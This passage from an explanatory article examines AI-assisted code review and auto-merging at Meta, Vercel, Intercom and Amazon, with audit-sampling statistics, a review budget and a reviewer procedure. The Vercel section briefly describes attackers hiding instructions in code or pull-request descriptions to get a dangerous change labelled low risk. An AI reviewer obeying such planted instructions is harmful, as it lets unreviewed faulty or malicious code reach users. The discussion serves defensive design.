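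The rates also use every change RADAR reviewed as the denominator, including those it did not merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from merged changes, the rates for merged changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would still be low, at about one thirty-first that of other changes, but the revert rate would be much less impressive, at a little over half that of other changes.

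The most relevant evidence is a footnote reporting that experts at Meta examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If that is right, skipping human review did not cause those incidents. However, the experts made this judgement in hindsight, and it doesn't cover faults that never became incidents, which would probably include a missing cent.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their comparison is not causal. A stronger test would be to pick changes at random from those that passed every check and have a person review them before merging. Any fault the reviewers found would be one that RADAR would have let through.

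Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automatic approvals without harming safety. But they report an approval rate of 60.31% under the new threshold and no earlier rate for comparison. Their revert and incident figures cover all 535,290 changes, so they can't show whether safety worsened after the threshold moved.

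The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. If this means that other changes took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70%, and if it means they took 4.3 times as long, the reduction was about 77%. Part of that reduction would again come from RADAR handling simpler changes.

### Rules at other companies

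The web-hosting company Vercel describes its much simpler procedure in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A Gemini model labels each pull request high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and always need human review. Styling, documentation, test and restructuring changes count as low risk. Regardless of the model's label, a person must review any pull request that changes 100 or more files or any file with designated owners.

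Vercel introduced the system gradually. For about three weeks, the model labelled changes without affecting them while the team corrected the model's prompt. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels, and low-risk changes started to merge automatically only after that stage. Kurup and colleagues plan a similar silent trial at Prime Video, whose freezes currently block every change.

At Vercel, none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because all the changes had the same risk label. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the harder ones. The difference between 0 and 2 could also easily be chance. The result makes it unlikely that skipping review caused a large increase in reverts, but it can't show that review made no difference to faults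 that nobody noticed.

Only one rollback during the trial involved an incident. The model had labelled the change high risk, and a person had then approved it. Sending a risky change to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer finds the fault.

Attackers can try to manipulate a model that approves code by hiding instructions to it in the code or description. Vercel's model can only choose between two labels, and changes from untrusted authors never merge automatically. According to Vercel, the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, since an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low risk. The rule about designated owners is a better defence because the model can't override it.

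The software company Intercom lets AI approve about 19% of its pull requests, according to *AI is approving our pull requests*. The AI reviewer does not approve large changes, which encourages developers to split them up, and any engineer can ask for a human review. To support the policy, Intercom cites backend revert rates of 0.53% for code written by AI and 5.39% for code written by people. Those rates don't measure how AI approval compares with human approval. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests but AI approves only about 19%, so people must have approved most of the AI-written ones.

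Amazon reportedly tightened its rules after several outages of its shopping site in March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day policy for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviewers for each change, document it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Fortune (2026) reported a plan for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

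The role of AI in the outages is disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that one involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

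That denial is compatible with the reported two-reviewer rule, because the rule depends on which system a change affects, not on who or what wrote the code. The affected system is also a more sensible basis for a rule, because a checkout error does the same harm whoever makes it, and developers can't always say how much of a change came from AI.

According to NDTV, the worst of the outages, on March 5, lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without formal approval. Requiring a second reviewer can't prevent such a deployment unless the release software blocks changes that lack the required approval.

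### Choosing exclusions and keeping them current

An article from the IET, a British engineering institution, shows why a human should always review some kinds of change, whatever their risk score. In its example, an agent adds a few lines that retry a failed payment, and the tests pass. But if the payment provider charges the customer and the app stops waiting before the confirmation arrives, the app sends the request again. The customer then pays twice unless something recognises the duplicate.

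The IET article recommends that changes involving payments, identity, permissions, data deletion or irreversible operations start at medium or high risk. A change's author can propose a level, but the people responsible for that code can raise it. For the restaurant, the list of higher-risk code should name `split_bill` as well as the `payments` folder.

A routing decision also has to apply to the exact version that merges. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a planned feature that assesses a change only once. If the author adds commits later, the feature shows reviewers how many were added but doesn't reassess the change. That may be adequate for advice, but a gate that worked this way would let an author get a low risk score for a documentation edit and then add payment code. RADAR requires a human-written change to be the latest published version.

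Changes to the rules need review too. Stark, of the software company Ona, reports that any change to Ona's approval criteria or to the AI reviewer's prompt needs permission from the head of product design and engineering. Ona treats replacing the AI model as a policy change. This is a good precaution because a new model may miss faults that the old one caught, even if the rules stay the same.

### Auditing changes that skip review

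*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a system that misclassifies a risky change as safe will also skip the review that might have exposed the mistake. It suggests adding a stage to check routing decisions. The method that takes the least work is to have people review a random sample of the changes that qualified for automatic merging.

Suppose that a share p of those changes are faulty, and that auditors find every fault in the ones they check. The probability that a random sample of n changes contains no faults is

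(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 / n.

If the auditors find no faults in 300 changes, the fault rate is therefore probably below about 1%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 changes without a fault. Finding a few faults doesn't make the audit useless, but it raises the limit:

| Faults found in 300 changes | Upper limit on the fault rate |
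|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

For Meta, 3,000 audits would cover less than 1% of the changes RADAR has merged. A small company might need years to do that many.

The limit depends on how many of the faults the auditors notice. If they notice half, a clean sample of 300 puts the limit at 2% instead of 1%. If they approve everything without reading it, they will also find no faults, and the result will be meaningless. This is a real danger, since 70% of optional reviews of low-risk changes at Vercel produced no comments.

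An audit should therefore be more thorough than an ordinary review. The auditor of a `split_bill` change could write tests from the acceptance criteria before reading the code. The team can estimate how many faults auditors miss by occasionally including an old change that later proved faulty among the changes to audit, without telling the auditors which one it is.

The sample also has to be random. The formula doesn't apply if developers volunteer their changes or auditors choose the ones that look interesting. The best time to draw the sample is after changes pass every automated check but before they merge, so that the auditors' findings can still prevent harm. Neither the developer nor the agent should know in advance which changes people will audit.

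Incident records can't replace these audits because they leave out faults that go unnoticed. They do cover every merged change, so they are better for measuring rare and obvious failures.

### A weekly review budget

Suppose the restaurant app's developers produce 400 changes a week, and ten of them can each spend seven hours on review, for a total of 70 hours. Forty of the changes affect payments, permissions or data deletion, and a careful review of each takes 30 minutes. The other 360 take 15 minutes each, so reviewing everything would take 110 hours.

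The team decides to review all 40 sensitive changes and the riskier half of the rest. The safer half can merge automatically, apart from a random sample of 20.

| Group | Changes | Reviewed | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, permissions and deletion | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Riskier half of the rest | 180 | 180 | 15 | 45 |
| Safer half of the rest | 180 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 400 | 240 | | 70 |

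To check this division, the team can estimate how much harm an hour of review prevents in each group:

harm prevented per hour = chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer finds it × cost of the fault / hours per review.

The next figures are also invented, and assume that reviewers find half of all faults:

| Group | Chance of a fault | Cost of a fault | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
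| Payments, permissions and deletion | 2% | $20,000 | $400 |
| Riskier half of the rest | 3% | $1,000 | $60 |
| Safer half of the rest | 0.5% | $500 | $5 |

By these estimates, reviewing the 160 changes that nobody reads would take 40 hours and prevent $200 of harm, which isn't worthwhile. The audits also prevent only $5 of harm an hour, but they are the only part of the budget that tests whether the 0.5% fault rate and the $500 cost per fault are right. If 5% of the supposedly safe changes were faulty, and each fault cost $5,000, reviewing them would prevent $500 of harm an hour, more than reviewing the payment code. The team should therefore set aside the five hours for audits in advance, so that urgent reviews don't take up that time.

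At 20 audits a week, the team needs 15 weeks to reach 300. If the auditors are thorough and find nothing, the team can be fairly confident that fewer than about two of the 180 changes each week are faulty. Reaching 3,000 would take almost three years, and by then the agents and the code would have changed so much that the early results would be out of date. A team of this size can't show that its fault rate is below 0.1%, so it should keep any code that needs such a low rate on the list for human review.

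### When to tighten the threshold

It is best to decide what will count as a bad result before the audits begin, when nobody has an interest in explaining it away. For this team, a reasonable rule would be to tighten the threshold as soon as a third fault turns up in a block of 300 audits. The table shows how often that would happen at different fault rates, again assuming that the auditors find every fault:

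| True fault rate | Chance of three or more faults in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

The rule would rarely penalise a safe system and would nearly always detect one with a 2% fault rate, although this might take up to 15 weeks. After a single serious fault, such as a double charge, the team should immediately require human review for that kind of change rather than wait for two more faults, much as Meta blocks a set of instructions that has caused an incident.

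The revert rate for a whole codebase is a poor substitute for this rule. Vercel planned to stop its trial if that rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%. Because 58% of changes merged automatically, the revert rate among those changes would have had to rise by about six percentage points to push the total that high. Vercel also compared the revert rate of unreviewed changes with a separate limit of 1%, which is much more useful.

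Some reasons to tighten the threshold are temporary. Abreu and colleagues describe Meta holding back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends and the riskiest 50% around Black Friday. A restaurant app might tighten its threshold on Valentine's Day. After switching AI models, the team can return to the stricter threshold until it has audited enough of the new model's work.

If the restaurant's developers tightened the rule so that only the safest 20% of ordinary changes could merge automatically, people would have to review another 108 changes a week, which would take 27 hours they don't have. They could take the time from other work, or limit how many changes their agents submit, as Meta's daily caps do. Cutting the audits would be the worst choice, because the team would lose its evidence about the system just when it had reason to doubt it.

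The same problem arises if the volume of code keeps growing. With twice as many changes, the sensitive ones alone would take 40 of the 70 hours. The team might try to make up the difference by reviewing faster. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that Salesforce saw signs of this when its code volume rose by about 30%. Review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which they took to mean that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with those changes. If the restaurant's reviewers approve payment changes in five minutes instead of 30, the work will still fit the time budget, but the changes won't get the review that the budget assumes.

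## What human reviewers catch, and what to show them

The restaurant's review budget was based on the assumption that people find half of the faults in the code they read. That figure was invented, and a real one is hard to find because most studies of code review record only reviewers' comments, which can't reveal the faults they missed.

### What reviewers comment on

Most code review comments are not about defects, although developers generally say that they review code to find defects. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent made up most of the comments at Microsoft. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Beller and colleagues, in which about 15% of the edits that developers made in response to reviews were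 functional, such as corrections to logic. The rest made the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation.

Reviewers may find most faults even if few of their comments are about faults. Suppose they find all five faults in a set of changes and also make 30 suggestions about names and layout. Only 14% of their comments would concern faults. But a team that relies on review mainly to check behaviour will still get mostly comments about maintainability.

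Human reviewers also comment on a wider range of topics than AI reviewers do. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about improving the code or detecting defects. Human reviewers also asked how the code worked, discussed its testing and passed on knowledge.

### Experiments on how people judge changes

The most relevant experiment is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which 385 participants reviewed a set of edits and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a suggestion as human or AI work had no clear effect.

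Large changes probably cause similar trouble. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite earlier studies in which review comments on larger changes were less often useful. A reviewer is therefore more likely to approve a mistake when an agent submits a long, tangled change.

Labelling code as AI-generated can still affect how people read it. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers gave some passages this label. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it had the label, but the distance their eyes jumped between points, a measure of how closely somebody is reading, hardly changed. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped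 them find more.

For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security flaws. AI models had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of them and let them switch. Most participants ignored this, though some switched to the supposedly human patch. Apart from correctness, participants preferred patches that made it clear how they fixed the flaw, kept existing functions working and looked easy to install. The preference for clarity is a little worrying, because an agent can explain a wrong patch clearly.

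These experiments provide little evidence about how passing tests and time pressure, which reviewers face every day, affect their work. Iannone and colleagues told every participant that the patches had passed their tests, and Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests, so neither study compared people who saw a passing result with people who didn't. None of the three experiments was designed to measure the effect of a tighter deadline. It is reasonable to suspect that passing tests and a long review queue both make reviewers less careful, but there isn't enough evidence here for a team to put a number on either effect.

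Giving people an AI-written review to start from may not help them find serious faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI-written review. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the AI review drew developers' attention to particular parts of the code and led them to report more minor issues, but it did not increase the number of serious issues they found or save them time. AI reviewers have improved much since then, but the effect on attention could persist, because a reviewer who starts from a list of comments will tend to look at the code those comments discuss.

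### How much review AI-written changes get

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured code review in 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. From late 2025 to mid-2026, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the merged changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

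The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor instead of by change, which suggests that most of it comes from a few prolific contributors whose many changes get less review. The rate was far lower for 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes, and at its lowest was under 30%.

Reviewers also comment less per line of code. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code from the median regular contributor rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures gives 1.0 to 1.3 times the earlier number of comments per contributor, so reviewers seem to be writing about as many as before. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates, but it fits what He and colleagues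 found at one company, where commenting also stayed level as the load grew.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined a wider range of GitHub projects and found that 61% of AI-written changes got no review of any kind. In projects that also had human-written changes in the data, the figure was only 29%, so whether a change gets reviewed seems to depend a good deal on the project. The next table compares changes within those projects, using percentages calculated from the study's counts.

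| | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person or an AI | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments that instructed an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People took part in reviewing about the same share of AI-written and human-written changes, but a quarter of their comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed style check. The rest include remarks as brief as "thanks", so counting comments overstates how much checking people did. A dashboard that shows only whether a person took part would not show this difference between the two kinds of change.

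### The evidence practitioners ask for

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written changes. Each answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
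| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If part of the change remains uncertain, I block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If part of the change remains uncertain, I approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| I stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for an AI-written change but less likely to accept them as sufficient. That is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, since a passing test may only check for the code's faulty behavior.

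Among the 158 who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its business rules, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Such code is hard to review because an agent's code is usually tidy whether or not it works, so reviewers don't get the warning that a beginner's clumsy code would give them. For example, the faulty one-line `split_bill` looks as if someone who knows Python well wrote it.

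In the same survey, reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), respondents mostly said that the person who submits a change should show that it is sound. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Before starting to review an AI-written change, 66.5% wanted it to pass its automated checks, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

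Respondents also said whether they would be likely to accept a change that had passed its automated checks without asking for further explanation:

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
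| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The drop is largest for restructuring changes, although the routing rules at Meta and Vercel treat them as relatively safe. The respondents' caution is another reason to run a differential test on these changes.

These answers describe what people say they do. Rahman and colleagues also warn that the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than the table suggests. A team that demanded extra evidence for every AI-written change would waste effort on those that already have good evidence.

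### Whether to end mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change, because agents can now serve every purpose of review, from finding defects to explaining the code to colleagues. People can't keep up with the volume of changes, and they tend to approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests. Review also takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations.

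The criticism of human review fits the rise in approvals without comment that He and colleagues found.

The case for agents is weaker. Monperrus cites their success on more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but that benchmark measures how well they write fixes, not how well they review them, and a fix can pass its tests and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues tested reviewing directly, on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge.

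| Bugs | Found by the best agent in its top five comments |
|---|---|
| Caught by human reviewers before the merge | 79.6% |
| Missed by human reviewers and found later | 64.2% |
| All | 71.9% |

The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed, but it missed a fifth of those that people had caught. A team that used both would find more bugs than either alone. The benchmark can't show whether the agent or human reviewers are better, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. It also counts only the known bugs an agent finds, so an agent could score well while raising many false alarms.

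Agents are improving quickly, and the best result five months earlier was 47.7%. But they did worse on large, varied changes, and much worse on 800 tasks from one company's private code, where they more often needed knowledge of the wider project to recognise a bug.

To address missed defects, Monperrus proposes that several independent agents must agree before a change can merge. That would catch some mistakes, but programs written separately by different models often fail on the same inputs, and reviewers may also miss the same defects. Monperrus also concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of attackers hiding instructions in the code.

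No reviewer can check code against a requirement that nobody has written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with a planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. It found bugs that broke a business rule between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on how easily a reader could infer the rule. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate, and in all five reviews the AI raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

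Monperrus accepts much of this. Under the proposal, people would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The disagreement is mainly about how many changes fall into that last group. There may be many, and a team can't always recognise them in advance. For example, the owner's first request left out the rule about the leftover cent, and nothing about the one-line function would have shown that a rule was missing.

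The other objection concerns responsibility. If a faulty payment change overcharges customers, somebody has to explain the decision, repair the damage and change how the team works. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is close to Monperrus's view of rubber-stamping, but they propose the opposite remedy. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, any release that depended on that work would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for laboratories that build advanced AI and have not yet tried them. The audits would be too much for a restaurant app, but a team lead could occasionally ask for the same kind of explanation of a payment change.

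On this evidence, a team can reasonably stop requiring a person to read every line. The team still needs someone to decide what each change should do and take responsibility for the result, and that person needs better information than a list of edited lines.

### A procedure for the reviewer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop `split_bill` from crashing, and the agent adds the line `n = max(n, 1)` to the correct version, so that zero diners again become one. Every test passes, and an AI reviewer might well approve the line as a harmless precaution. A human reviewer could handle it in four steps:

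1. **Read the specification before the code.** It says that there is at least one diner and doesn't mention what should happen if a waiter enters zero.
2. **Read the change in behaviour as one sentence, with a concrete input.** "With 0 diners, a 10-cent bill used to cause an error and now returns one share of 10 cents." A differential test that includes invalid inputs can supply this sentence.
3. **See what nobody tested.** The tests cover 1 to 50 diners. None enters zero, and none checks what the waiter sees after an error.
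4. **Record a decision and the reason for it.** "Rejected. Zero diners is a typing mistake, so the waiter should see a message. The owner agrees. Add this to the specification and test it."

The reviewer reads the edited lines after the third step, already knowing what to look for. In this case the code does what the agent intended, so reading it more closely would not have resolved the question. If the agent had submitted the faulty one-liner instead, the reviewer would have seen the missing cent in the second step and could have rejected the change without reading any code.

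The second step has the best evidence, from a trial in which Meta asked engineers whether they had intended a change in behaviour. Those engineers had written the changes themselves, so a reviewer who didn't write the code may find the question harder.

The evidence for reading the specification before the code is indirect. Language models that see faulty code before writing tests tend to accept its faults, and people may do the same. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt attached to the AI-labelled code, and some of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. The experiment did not measure whether this helped them find faults.

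The case for listing what nobody tested comes from reasoning and what practitioners say they want. The list should include any concerns an AI reviewer raised, even if it approved the change. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), one AI reviewer, a Haiku model, approved 28 wrong patches but described the defect in 16 of those reviews. A gate that uses only the verdict would discard those descriptions. The tool can hide these comments until the human reviewer has finished the first two steps, to avoid steering their attention.

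To support recording a reason, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. That experiment was not about code review, and people could easily type "looks good" in a compulsory text box. A useful reason names an input or a rule, as the one about zero diners does.

The procedure will work poorly if the change is too complicated to describe in a sentence or two. In the experiment with 385 participants, complexity made people more likely to accept mistakes, which is a direct reason to send such a change back. An agent can split a change into smaller ones with little effort, and each will be easier to describe and test.

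A team can also test the procedure on its own code. It could collect past changes, some of which later proved faulty, and give half of its reviewers the usual list of edits and the other half the four steps. To judge whether the steps are worth using, the team could compare how many faults each group finds, how many good changes it rejects and how many minutes it takes. The restaurant's developers could then replace the invented 50% in their review budget with a measured figure.
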